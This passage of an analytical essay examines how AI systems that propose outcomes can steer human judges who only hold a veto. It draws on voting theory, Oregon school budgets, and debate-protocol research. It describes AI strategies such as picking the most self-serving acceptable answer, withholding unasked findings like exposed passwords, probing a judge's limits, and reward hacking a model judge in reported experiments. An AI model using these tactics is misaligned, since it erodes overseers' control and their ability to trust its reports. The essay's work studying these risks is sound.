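3. The AI system proposes the acceptable figure closest to *s*. This is *s* itself if the judge would accept it, and otherwise 2*v* − *q*. The result is the smaller of the two, min(*s*, 2*v* − *q*).

Suppose the judge's ideal is for the company to merge 50% unread, and the system's best figure is 90%. If the company now merges 20% unread and will keep doing so after a rejection, the system can propose 80% and the judge will accept, because 80% and 20% are both 30 points from the judge's ideal. (This assumes that an indifferent judge accepts. If not, the system can propose 79%, which is one point closer to the judge's ideal than 20% is.) If the company now merged 45% unread, the most the system could get would be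 55%.

| Fallback | Figures the judge accepts | Result | Distance from the judge's ideal | Distance after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 40 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The judge has the same preference and the same power to refuse in every row. Only the fallback changes, and the judge doesn't choose it.

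This result does not depend on fooling the judge. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know exactly what each outcome would be worth to them. A perfect proof system could at best give a real judge the knowledge that the judge in the model already has, and the judge in the model still ends up with 80 when the fallback is 20. This is the main reason to doubt that soundness can turn a veto into something more.

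Romer and Rosenthal's assumptions differ slightly from the ones above. Their officials want the largest budget they can get, although the results barely change if the officials have an ideal figure instead. They also don't assume that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally, which is the assumption behind the formula 2*v* − *q*. The important assumption is that only one party can make proposals, so voters can't hold out for the budget they want.

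They also reached the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can raise a modest sum without asking them. If voters must approve all taxes, a refusal can mean having no schools, so they will approve an extravagant budget to avoid that. The threat is weaker if officials can raise some money on their own. A company that lets nothing run until the judge approves it could put its judge in the same position as voters who must approve all taxes. The judge could veto everything, but using the veto would have serious consequences.

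### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the model. School districts there needed voters' approval to spend above a limit that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Officials in the 1970s could not change that limit, and in many districts it was zero or close to it.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher where voters believed the fallback was just below this level than where voters believed it was just above. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%.

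A "no" vote also gained the voters very little. The budget passed on the first vote in 69 districts. The other 42 lowered their average proposal from $985 per student to $973 for the second vote. Sixteen of them proposed the same budget again, and three proposed slightly more. All 42 had passed a budget by the fourth vote.

But unlike the model's fully informed judge, these voters behaved as if state grants, which averaged about $229 per student, did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30%, roughly twice the effect of a fallback just below the threshold. It also made the threat stronger, since nearly every district would have been above $211 if voters had counted the grants. Much of the officials' advantage in Oregon therefore came from voters' ignorance, which better verification might correct. That verification would have to cover the fallback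 as well as the proposal, because voters with proof that the proposed budget was accurate still would not have known what would happen if they rejected it.

*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) reports a different pattern in Oregon referendums held between 1981 and 1986. Large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar, which is hard to explain if voters never notice the aid. Yet these districts relied on inadequate fallback budgets.

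A change in Oregon law provides cleaner evidence. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed each district a fallback of at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation, if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" made it much harder for officials to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Voters could still only accept or reject a budget, but their vote gave them more power because the law limited how low the fallback could be.

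Officials don't always push this advantage as far as they can. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like the budget-maximisers of the theory, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted, perhaps because superintendents in small towns see the voters in daily life. How far a proposer uses a monopoly on proposals depends on the proposer's goals, which for an AI system depend largely on its training.

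### A proposer who can try again

In the 1978 model, the proposer makes one offer. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), one agenda-setter makes a proposal in each of several rounds, and voters decide by majority whether it replaces the current policy. Only the policy left after the last round takes effect, and the voters know this and plan ahead.

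Their example has four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. The following table gives three voters' rankings.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The current policy is *z*, and all three voters prefer it to *w*. With three rounds, the setter gets *w* anyway. She proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and a majority approves each one. Voters 1 and 3 foresee this, but if they refuse *y* in the first round, the setter still has two rounds left, enough to move the policy from *z* to *x*. They like *x* even less than *w*, so they vote for *y*.

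Ali and colleagues prove that if voters' preferences are "manipulable", the setter always gets her favourite policy given enough rounds, whatever policy she starts from. Preferences are manipulable when, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters prefer to it. This condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more dimensions, and it also holds when she can add side payments to her proposals.

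The result doesn't extend to a single judge with consistent preferences. Once the judge's favourite policy is in place, the judge prefers no alternative, so the condition fails. The result could apply to a panel that decides by majority what an AI system should do, and some ways of pooling many people's verdicts are close to majority voting.

The setter also loses much of her power if the voters can keep reconsidering forever, according to earlier studies that Ali and colleagues discuss. A setter therefore gains from "inventing excuses" for a deadline, and a panel would be unwise to let the system that makes the proposals set the deadline.

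### What the proposer doesn't know, and what it can reveal

The proposer in the original model knows exactly what the judge will accept. A proposer who doesn't know this has to be more careful. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines this case and lets the proposer offer a menu of options from which the vetoer may choose.

Suppose the AI system in the company example, which earns most at 90, can't determine whether the judge's ideal is 30 or 50. The fallback is 20, so a judge whose ideal is 30 will accept nothing above 40, and proposing 80 risks a rejection. If 50 is the less likely ideal, and the system's reward falls steadily with distance from 90, its best move is to offer a choice between 40 and 60. The judge whose ideal is 30 takes 40. The judge whose ideal is 50 takes 60, which is 20 points closer to that ideal than the 80 the system would have proposed if it could determine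 which judge it faced.

A judge of AI systems may find it hard to hide the limit of what they will accept. As *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* points out, a proposer learns something about the vetoer's preferences from a rejection and can change its next offer accordingly. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that Oregon's school officials learned from lost votes, but those officials held only a few votes a year. A prover that trains on thousands of verdicts has a much better chance of finding the judge's limit.

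The proposer may also have information that the judge wants. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) let the proposer run an experiment to persuade the vetoer. In models of this kind, the proposer designs the experiment but can't falsify the result. They find that when the proposer expects its interests to differ enough from the vetoer's, it chooses to reveal some information, which benefits it and gives it more scope to use its agenda power.

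Honest information can help the proposer, as a small example shows. Suppose the judge's ideal is 50 if the company's automatic tests are reliable and 0 if they aren't, and the judge thinks these equally likely. The judge's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. If the fallback is 20, the judge will accept at most 30.

Now the AI system offers an audit of the tests. If the audit finds them reliable, the system proposes 80 and the judge accepts. If not, the company stays at 20. The average result rises from 30 to 50, a large gain for the system. The judge's average squared distance from the ideal is 650 with or without the audit, so the system gets all the benefit, even though the judge has learned something true and important.

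A soundness theorem wouldn't help here because nobody has made a false claim. The judge would need some say over what follows from the audit, such as the right to propose 50 once the tests have passed.

### Power over what comes up for decision

Political scientists had reached similar conclusions before anyone wrote down the model. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the power to define the alternatives matters more than any other, because it determines which conflicts people fight about and therefore who can win. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), criticised colleagues who measured power by watching who won open disputes. They described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, which would leave no disagreement in the minutes.

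Transcripts of AI debates have the same limitation, which makes the argument hard to test. Anyone can allege that somebody kept an issue off the agenda, but the allegation needs some evidence of what would otherwise have come up.

Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) explicitly separates knowledge from agenda power. It lists "enlightened understanding", which roughly means that citizens have a good chance to find out which choice would serve them best, and control of the agenda as separate criteria for a democratic process. An assembly of perfectly informed citizens would still lack control of the agenda if it could vote only on items sent by a foreign governor. Soundness contributes to enlightened understanding, but a judge could have perfect understanding without any control of the agenda.

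Dahl allowed citizens to delegate the work of drawing up agendas as long as they could take it back. By this standard, a judge could let AI systems write all the proposals and still be in charge, provided that the judge, or the people the judge acts for, could reclaim the job and were still able to do it.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the idea directly to AI. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to identify three ways in which people could lose control of collective decisions. AI systems could replace the people who decide, join the deciding group, or shape which alternatives reach the people who still decide. The report calls the last of these "AI agenda control". In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux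 calls it the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out.

Moon and Boudreaux focus their proposed measurements on decisive coalitions, the groups with enough power to settle a choice. They would track how small these groups can be and how many of their members are human. These measures seem better suited to the other two dangers than to agenda control. A judge with a veto belongs to every group that can get a proposal through, so a head count would find a human in each group even if AI systems had written every proposal. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend separate tests of whether AI systems shape the alternatives people see, but their report presents a model and a research programme and does not measure how often this happens.

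Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the fallback. In the pull-request example, the judge never rejects anything, whether the result is the judge's ideal of 50 or a distant 80. Constant approval could mean that the system serves the judge well, that refusing would leave the judge worse off, or that the judge has stopped reading.

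Unlike the Oregon studies, the RAND work gives a reason to expect the fallback to get worse. Boudreaux warns that people who rely on AI systems may lose the skills they would need to take back control, and that removing the systems could become very costly. In the 1978 model, this lowers *q*. If the fallback drops from 45 to 20 because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, the same judge will accept 80 instead of 55 without any change of opinion. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making. For a judge with only a veto, that check may matter as much as the accuracy of the verdicts.

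### The last judge and the genie with a preview

Some early proposals for controlling very powerful AI systems gave a human almost exactly this kind of veto. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an AI system that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and then act on it. As a possible safeguard, he discussed a "last judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop it but not revise it.

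Montesquieu would have recognised a good reason for limiting the last judge to accepting or rejecting, which is that someone who could revise the outcome could impose their own preferences on everyone else. But the limit also makes the judge's choice depend on the fallback, the world without the system. If that world looks bleak, a sensible judge will approve an outcome that is only somewhat better, even if a far better one was possible. Whether the system offers the far better one depends on how well its builders specified its goal.

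Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "genie", an AI system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie with a preview first shows the user the main consequences it predicts and asks for confirmation. The user has more power than the last judge, and in Montesquieu's terms some power of resolving, because the user starts the process and can give a different command after seeing a bad preview.

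How much the manager decides depends on how specific the command is. If a manager asks the genie to cut costs by a tenth, there may be hundreds of ways to do it, and the genie picks the one that appears in the preview. It also decides which consequences count as the main ones. A manager who approves the plan has chosen the goal but had only a veto over the method. If the method puts 40 people out of work, the manager might have preferred one of the others.

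### Claims that are true or false

Defenders of the judge's authority can object that a theory of budgets seems irrelevant to proofs. People can reasonably want budgets of different sizes, but a claim such as "this function returns 7" is either true or false. It isn't a point on a line between what the judge wants and what the prover wants.

But proposals can reach a judge as claims. In the pull-request example with a fallback of 20, the prover might claim that merging 80% unread is at least as good, by the judge's own standard, as merging 20%. That claim is true, and so is the same claim about 50 or any other figure from 20 to 80. The claim about 85 is false, and a sound protocol will almost certainly reject it. Soundness therefore protects the judge from anything worse than the fallback, but the judge in the 1978 model already had that protection. Soundness doesn't make the prover submit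 the claim about 50 rather than the one about 80.

Ordinary technical claims also leave the AI room to choose. There may be a dozen correct ways to write a new feature, one of which ties the company to an expensive supplier. If the judge is asked to accept the claim that the code is correct, that claim is true whichever version the AI wrote.

The objection succeeds when the prover has nothing to choose. If someone else asks what a function returns on a given input, only one answer is right, and under a sound protocol the prover can't get any other answer accepted. The debates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise are close to this case, so the debaters don't have agenda power, though whoever selects the questions may.

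The wording of the claim can also remove this power. Suppose the prover has to show that no other percentage would be better by the judge's standard. If the judge's ideal is 50, only 50 meets that test, so a prover that proposes 80 will lose. The judge gets the ideal result without making a proposal, and the fallback no longer matters as long as the prover still finds it worthwhile to make an offer.

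Proving that a plan is the best one takes much more than proving that it is better than the fallback, which only requires comparing the two. The prover has to rule out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and the judge's standard has to be complete enough to rank them all. That is easy when the choice is a percentage between 0 and 100. With a contract or a new law, people may be able to say whether a draft is acceptable long before they can say whether it is the best possible. If the protocol only checks whether a draft is acceptable, the prover chooses among the acceptable drafts.

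## The case that the protocol's designers hold the power

On a third view, the protocol's designer holds the power because the designer makes decisions such as whether a prover must show that its draft is the best possible or merely acceptable.

The formal model offers initial support for this view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as the strategies available to each debater plus the verifier *V*, and the definition doesn't include a person. If "the verifier accepts" means that a program somebody wrote has returned a high enough number, it seems odd to credit the acceptance to the person who answered one of the program's questions.

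### What the designer settles first

Before a debate starts, the designer has to decide:

- which questions come up, and how often
- what makes an answer correct
- who speaks when, and for how long
- what the judge hears about the task and the debaters
- what each side earns from each verdict
- how much support a claim needs to count as accepted

The designers' decisions limit even the choices that seem to be left to the provers. In prover-estimator debate, Alice picks her own subclaims, but a rule that everyone knows beforehand determines what the answers to those subclaims imply about the larger claim.

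The payoffs determine how much a human answer is worth. Alice can earn up to 1 in the last round, which depends on that answer, but at most 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> for her opening claim. With *d* = 3, the human answer can count for 16 times as much as the opening claim if *ρ* = 2, and 256 times as much if *ρ* = 4. The person who gives the answer has no say in these payoffs. The designer isn't entirely free to set them either, because the proof needs rewards that grow from round to round so that an honest Alice who has lost a little each time Bob lied can recover those losses at the end.

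The threshold for acceptance can matter just as much. Under the 2025 safety case sketch from UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), a company would use an AI-written research paper only if it survived all *n* debates about it. Suppose a good paper survives each debate with probability 95% and a bad one with probability 50%, independently. A single debate lets through half of the bad papers. Ten debates let through only about one in a thousand, but they also reject 40% of the good ones. Whoever sets *n* decides how many good papers to lose to stop bad ones.

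### Better judges or better rules

Researchers at OpenAI found out early how much the rules matter. In *Writeup*, an account of their work in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which people stood in for the AI systems. The debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

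At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The dishonest ones ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked their own questions, and often gained control of the "narrative flow". Barnes and colleagues then tried better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

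So they changed the rules, and both debaters now write at the same time. Each makes an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, then objects to the other's argument. If a debater contests an objection, the next round can be about that objection alone, and so on down to a fixed depth. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

Such short claims created a new problem because they could be ambiguous. A dishonest debater could write that an iceberg's displacement increases when the air inside it escapes, then decide whether "iceberg" meant the ice alone or the ice plus the air, depending on the objection. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later objection, so it can't choose the meaning that suits it.

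They thought this helped, but they had given up statistical comparisons to work faster, so it is hard to tell how much each rule helped. Their account does support the narrower point that an hour of a clever judge's attention wasn't enough to fix the free-text debates, and that they tried to fix them by changing the rules.

The designers also had to choose a default for arguments in which no one can show a flaw. The 2019 rules treat an argument as correct if the opposing debater can't show a flaw in it. Prover-estimator debate has the opposite default, so the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. If both debaters believe a pull request contains a bug but neither can find it, the coder wins under the 2019 rules and the reviewer wins under the prover-estimator rules, even with the same code, debaters and judge.

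Lawyers call this the burden of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a good reason for placing it where they do, since the older default let obfuscated arguments through. But choosing where to place it is still a decision about which mistake is worse, and the judge doesn't make that decision in either protocol.

### What a word limit did for a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how such rules affect systems that learn from the verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

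In experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Alice solves competition-style maths problems and Bob criticises her solutions. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the rest. Training changes only the debaters. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

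The comparison runs left Bob out. Alice soon began adding comments to her solutions that imitated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

When Bob took part, with his critique limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and it held up instead of collapsing. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the one without him.

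In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless designers restrict the players. This is the strongest evidence for the designers' importance, because the same judge gave useful verdicts with the limit and nearly useless ones without it. But the limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

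The runs without a limit were preliminary, and the two-point gain at the peak comes from only four debate runs and three comparison runs. The judge was also a model, and it marked problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive nonsense may be harder for a judge to spot in problems without known answers.

An extra turn could also make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Alice trained with this judge became nearly as accurate when she could reply to Bob's critique as she had with the stronger judge and no reply.

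### Instructions and incentives

The players' instructions affected their behavior much less than their rewards did. Bob's default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but he got more reward when Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded. In other runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but training still raised her accuracy to about the same peak as without that instruction.

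Even the way of counting votes may have shaped Bob's behaviour. He learned to quibble about the wording of problems, for example over whether a number had to be real, which sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely most of them. Because every vote earned him something, quibbling could pay. If the side with more votes had taken the whole reward, quibbling would usually have earned him nothing. (Kenton and colleagues didn't report a test of that rule.)

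The judge's instructions also defined what counts as wrong. If Alice relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge was supposed to call her solution incorrect. This rule is a sensible precaution against invented theorems, but a judge who follows it will sometimes reject a solution whose final answer is right.

Designers also choose what the judge believes about the debaters. Kenton and colleagues told the judge that Bob had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was false under his default instructions, although it described fairly well what he learned to do. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, while acknowledging that nothing guarantees this. They reasoned that if honesty wins whenever the assumption holds, honesty is the best way to play. But a judge who trusts the assumption will reason from it in every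 debate, including those where both debaters are lying.

### Keeping questions away from the judge

So far, the designers' choices have mostly affected how accurately the judge rules. A designer can also limit what the judge may rule on.

UK AISI limits its sketch to technical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgements. It expects people to have less systematic bias on technical questions, and the guarantee depends on human answers being mostly right, so the restriction makes the safety argument stronger. The restriction also keeps people from ruling on the questions that many of them would least want to leave to an AI system.

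Someone has to enforce that boundary, and under the plan it is whoever monitors the conversations to keep them within scope. The sketch lets developers ask the system for help prioritising research directions, and it's hard to see how anyone can rank research projects without some view of what is worth achieving. The monitor will therefore end up deciding what counts as a value judgement, probably case by case.

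UK AISI also suggests that debaters might be allowed to block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. This could well improve the verdicts, but a designer would decide where human judgement is too unreliable to use, and a prover would then invoke that decision to keep a claim from the judge.

### A mistake in the theorem

A judge who relies on a soundness guarantee also relies on the designers' mathematics. The early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem contained an error that came from its definition of stability. The definition used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is to be wrong given the answers to others), which the correction replaced with marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is to be wrong taken alone).

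If two subclaims rely on the same document, each may have only a 1% chance of being wrong, but if one is wrong, the other almost certainly is too.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found the error and fixed it. A judge could not have found it by judging, because the person in the last round answers one small question and would answer it the same way under either definition. UK AISI had based its sketch on the protocol before the paper came out, though it specified that a full safety case should contain a proof.

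The judge therefore depended on a guarantee that only specialists could check. But the designers couldn't just declare the theorem true. Other mathematicians worked through their written definition and proof, and the definition had to change. The designers can set a word limit or add a line to the judge's instructions without having to pass that kind of check.

### The flying club

Designers can also steer a decision on purpose. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide which aircraft to own. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets down to a few hundred, and the members disagreed strongly about those. The club would choose by majority vote at a single meeting.

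Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the club's agenda, and they arranged the sequence of votes to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted. The club chose it. They discussed the lessons in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977). In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision, but added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

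An invented club of 100 members shows how this can work.

| Members | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
| 35 | Large planes | Mixed fleet | Small planes |
| 25 | Mixed fleet | Small planes | Large planes |

In head-to-head votes, the mixed fleet beats small planes by 60 to 40 and large planes by 65 to 35. The club could instead decide in two steps, with members voting at each step for the side that includes their favourite. If the chair first asks whether to have any large planes, 60 members vote yes. That rules out a fleet of only small planes, and the mixed fleet then beats the large planes.

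But if the chair first asks whether to mix sizes, only 25 of the 100 members vote yes. The members then choose between small planes and large ones, and small planes win 65 to 35. The club gets a fleet of small planes even though 60 members would rather have a mixed one.

Every member voted honestly, and nobody misled them about the planes. If the 35 who want large planes had seen where the votes were going, they would have protected themselves by voting to mix sizes. The method works on people who answer each question without planning ahead. A judge in a recursive debate is often in that position, answering one narrow question with little idea how the protocol will use the answer.

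### Whether general rules pick winners

Defenders of the judge can reply that general rules don't favour any particular claim if the designer fixes them before the questions are known, just as the people who wrote football's offside rule don't decide who wins a given match. They can add that a sound protocol leads to the same verdict whatever its designer hoped for.

For some claims, a designer's preferences provably have almost no effect on the verdict. Suppose two designers who want opposite answers each write a complete and sound protocol, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. As long as an honest and able prover argues for the true claims, the two protocols' verdicts differ at most 2% of the time. The flying club had no such protection, because there was no correct fleet to choose.

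The argument works only if both designers mean the same thing by "true". When truth depends on instructions for consulting people, the designer who writes the instructions helps define it. One designer might ask people whether an ordinary reader would understand each passage of a contract, and another might ask whether a court would enforce it. The same contract can pass one test and fail the other, even if both protocols are sound.

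The two protocols also have to accept the same true claims, and real protocols don't. Prover-estimator debate rejects true claims supported only by delicate arguments. One failed test may show that a program has a bug, while showing that it has none may take a thousand steps that all have to be right. A designer who knows this can predict which side will struggle. This advantage for the side claiming a bug may be what everyone wants in safety checks, but it comes from the choice of protocol, not from the facts about the program.

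Choosing a different protocol may exchange one weakness for another. UK AISI points out that prover-estimator debate may miss a term whose meaning changes from one subclaim to the next, as "displacement" did in the iceberg example. Cross-examination catches such changes, but the 2019 rules that included cross-examination were vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

Designers have less control than the list of their decisions suggests. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, and making Alice write in numbered steps. Both changes sounded helpful but did worse than leaving the judge alone with an ordinary solution. Even under the rules that worked, Bob learned to quibble. Designers who can't predict what a rule will do will struggle to use it to pick winners.

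But in practice designers rarely fix the rules before seeing any results, because they can watch what a rule does and then change it. Barnes and colleagues rewrote their rules after dishonest debaters won, and Kenton and colleagues added word limits after Bob won. Both teams knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a change was an improvement or merely convenient. A company that tunes a protocol for drafting laws or choosing research projects has no known answers to check against. It can only change the rules until the verdicts look right to the people adjusting the protocol. A judge who then follows the rules faithfully will tend to reach the verdicts those people already favoured.

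## Who chooses the claim that is judged

Soundness theorems start from a claim that somebody has already supplied, while the voting models let a proposer pick whichever claim suits it best. People who contrast the two are often describing different arrangements, because "the AI system chose the claim" can mean several things. A system chooses very little when it answers a yes-or-no question about a program, more when it writes the program, and more still when it decides which programs people should worry about.

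### Who picks what

In the single-prover proofs that Chen and colleagues study, both parties start with a description of a computation and an input *x*. The prover tries to show that the computation outputs 1 on *x*, and it can't swap *x* for an easier input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol likewise draws the question at random from *μ* before debater A speaks. The protocols differ more in who makes the later choices.

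| Protocol | Question | Answer | Subclaims | Point of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical interactive proof | Both parties receive it | Part of the claim they receive | The rules, if there are any subclaims | Verifier, often at random |
| Recursive debate | A random draw from *μ* | Debater A | Debater A | Debater B |
| Prover-estimator debate | A random draw from *μ* | Debater A | Debater A | Debater A |
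| Single-prover proofs with a human oracle | Both parties receive the computation and its input | Prover, who claims an output | The computation | Verifier, at random |

In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses every claim to be judged except the original question. This is safer than it sounds, because the choice doesn't help the prover if the estimator's probabilities hold up for whichever claim is picked.

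No prover appears in the "Question" column, partly because of how the theorems define the task. In Chen and colleagues' contract example, a language model writes the contract. To apply the theorem, somebody has to make the finished contract part of the input *x* and have the computation query a person about each passage. The contract then counts as given, although the model wrote all of it. The pull-request example has a similar gap, because debater A writes the whole pull request there but outputs only a single bit in the formal definition.

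*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an arrangement that gives the human much more control. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel. The organiser then draws requirements from the list at random and checks each against fixed records. Because the list is complete before the conversation starts, nothing the model says can change what the organiser might check.

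The organiser in this example sets the standard and picks every point to challenge, which is more than the person in a formal debate does. But there may be thousands of schedules without conflicts, and the model chooses which one the organiser sees.

### Closed questions, open requests and unasked claims

A closed question has one right answer. If someone asks how many primes there are up to a million, a prover facing a sound protocol must give the true figure or almost certainly lose. It can still choose how to argue, but not the outcome. Any power to set the agenda belongs to whoever asked the question, and that power can be considerable. For example, a manager who asks only whether a function returns the right value will not learn from the answer that the function takes an hour to run.

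*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate protocols, expects people to give AI agents tasks that are "high-level and somewhat open-ended", perhaps with some data sources and a question for the analysis to address. Two competent analysts could submit quite different reports on such a task, and a judge could properly accept either.

Suppose the schedule has eight speakers who each need one of eight slots in a single room, and all of them are available all day. None of the 40,320 possible orders has a conflict, so the model can choose any of them and truthfully claim that the schedule has no conflicts. Choosing one order takes about 15 bits of information, while the organiser's verdict is a single bit. The model could give the same speaker the best slot every year, and its claim would still be true.

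The organiser can reduce this leeway by adding requirements. A requirement that rules out half of the remaining schedules removes one bit, so about 15 such requirements would leave a single schedule. But the organiser has to know what to ask for, and people often realise they care about something only when they see a schedule that lacks it.

In the third case, the prover raises a claim unasked. An AI system that monitors a company's software might report that a page loads slowly, that a library is out of date, or that customers' passwords are visible in a log file. It might also report nothing. The prover chooses from all the true claims it can establish.

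Neither of the standard guarantees, soundness and completeness, limits which claims a system submits to the judge. Soundness doesn't apply to a system that stays silent, because it hasn't made a false claim, and completeness doesn't require a system to submit a true claim. A system that reports 50 slow pages and omits the passwords has violated neither guarantee, and the judge who accepted all 50 reports has made no mistakes.

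People can turn some claims that nobody has asked about into yes-or-no questions. If the manager asks whether any passwords are visible in the logs, soundness covers a false "no". The manager could also ask whether the list of reported problems is complete. That question covers problems nobody has thought of, but proving completeness requires a definition of what counts as a problem and a way to rule out any problem missing from the list. Without those, the manager is protected only on the subjects they think to raise.

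The budget models of proposal power barely apply to a prover answering a closed question. They fit an open request well, because the prover can choose its favourite among the answers the judge will accept. When nobody has asked for a claim, the prover may be able to withhold it unnoticed. The officials in those models lacked this power, because a school board that proposes nothing still has to keep schools open on the fallback budget, and voters notice.

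### The freedom left among acceptable answers

Pfau and Irving, in *Unexploitable search*, ask how to stop an AI system from misusing its choice among acceptable answers in tasks where no single bad answer would be a catastrophe. Their example is a system that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Over hundreds of requests, it could serve a purpose of its own without ever giving advice that a judge would reject.

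They describe the problem with two scores. *R*, the known reward, measures how good an answer is by the standard people have set, and *S* measures how well it serves a hidden objective. The aim is to keep the average *R* within a small margin of a near-optimal system's, while limiting how well any system can do on *S*. In the earlier example of a feature with a dozen correct versions, a system that always chooses the one tied to the expensive supplier could get full marks on both. A system that chooses at random among the twelve also gets full marks on *R*, but picks the supplier's version only one time in twelve.

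It is hard to make a system choose at random in a way that matters. If the reward favours variety, the system can vary the names of its variables and keep the same supplier. Another idea is to impose a random condition that only a few answers meet, so that the system can't just submit the answer it would have chosen anyway. But a long program leaves thousands of small choices open in its spacing, comments and names, and the system can adjust these to meet the condition without changing anything important. Pfau and Irving point out that a condition strict enough to prevent this would leave no efficient way to find an answer.

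They propose a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob sees the request and secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who doesn't know the test, gives her answer.
3. If the test doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If the test flags it, Bob wins, provided that he can produce an answer that scores about as well and passes the test.

Suppose there are four equally good designs for a program. Bob does best by secretly approving one and flagging the other three. If Alice always uses the design with the expensive supplier, Bob approves a different one and wins every time. If she only uses it more often than the others, he approves whichever design she uses least. Her best strategy is to use all four equally often, which wins her a quarter of the games, and nobody has to know about the supplier for this to work.

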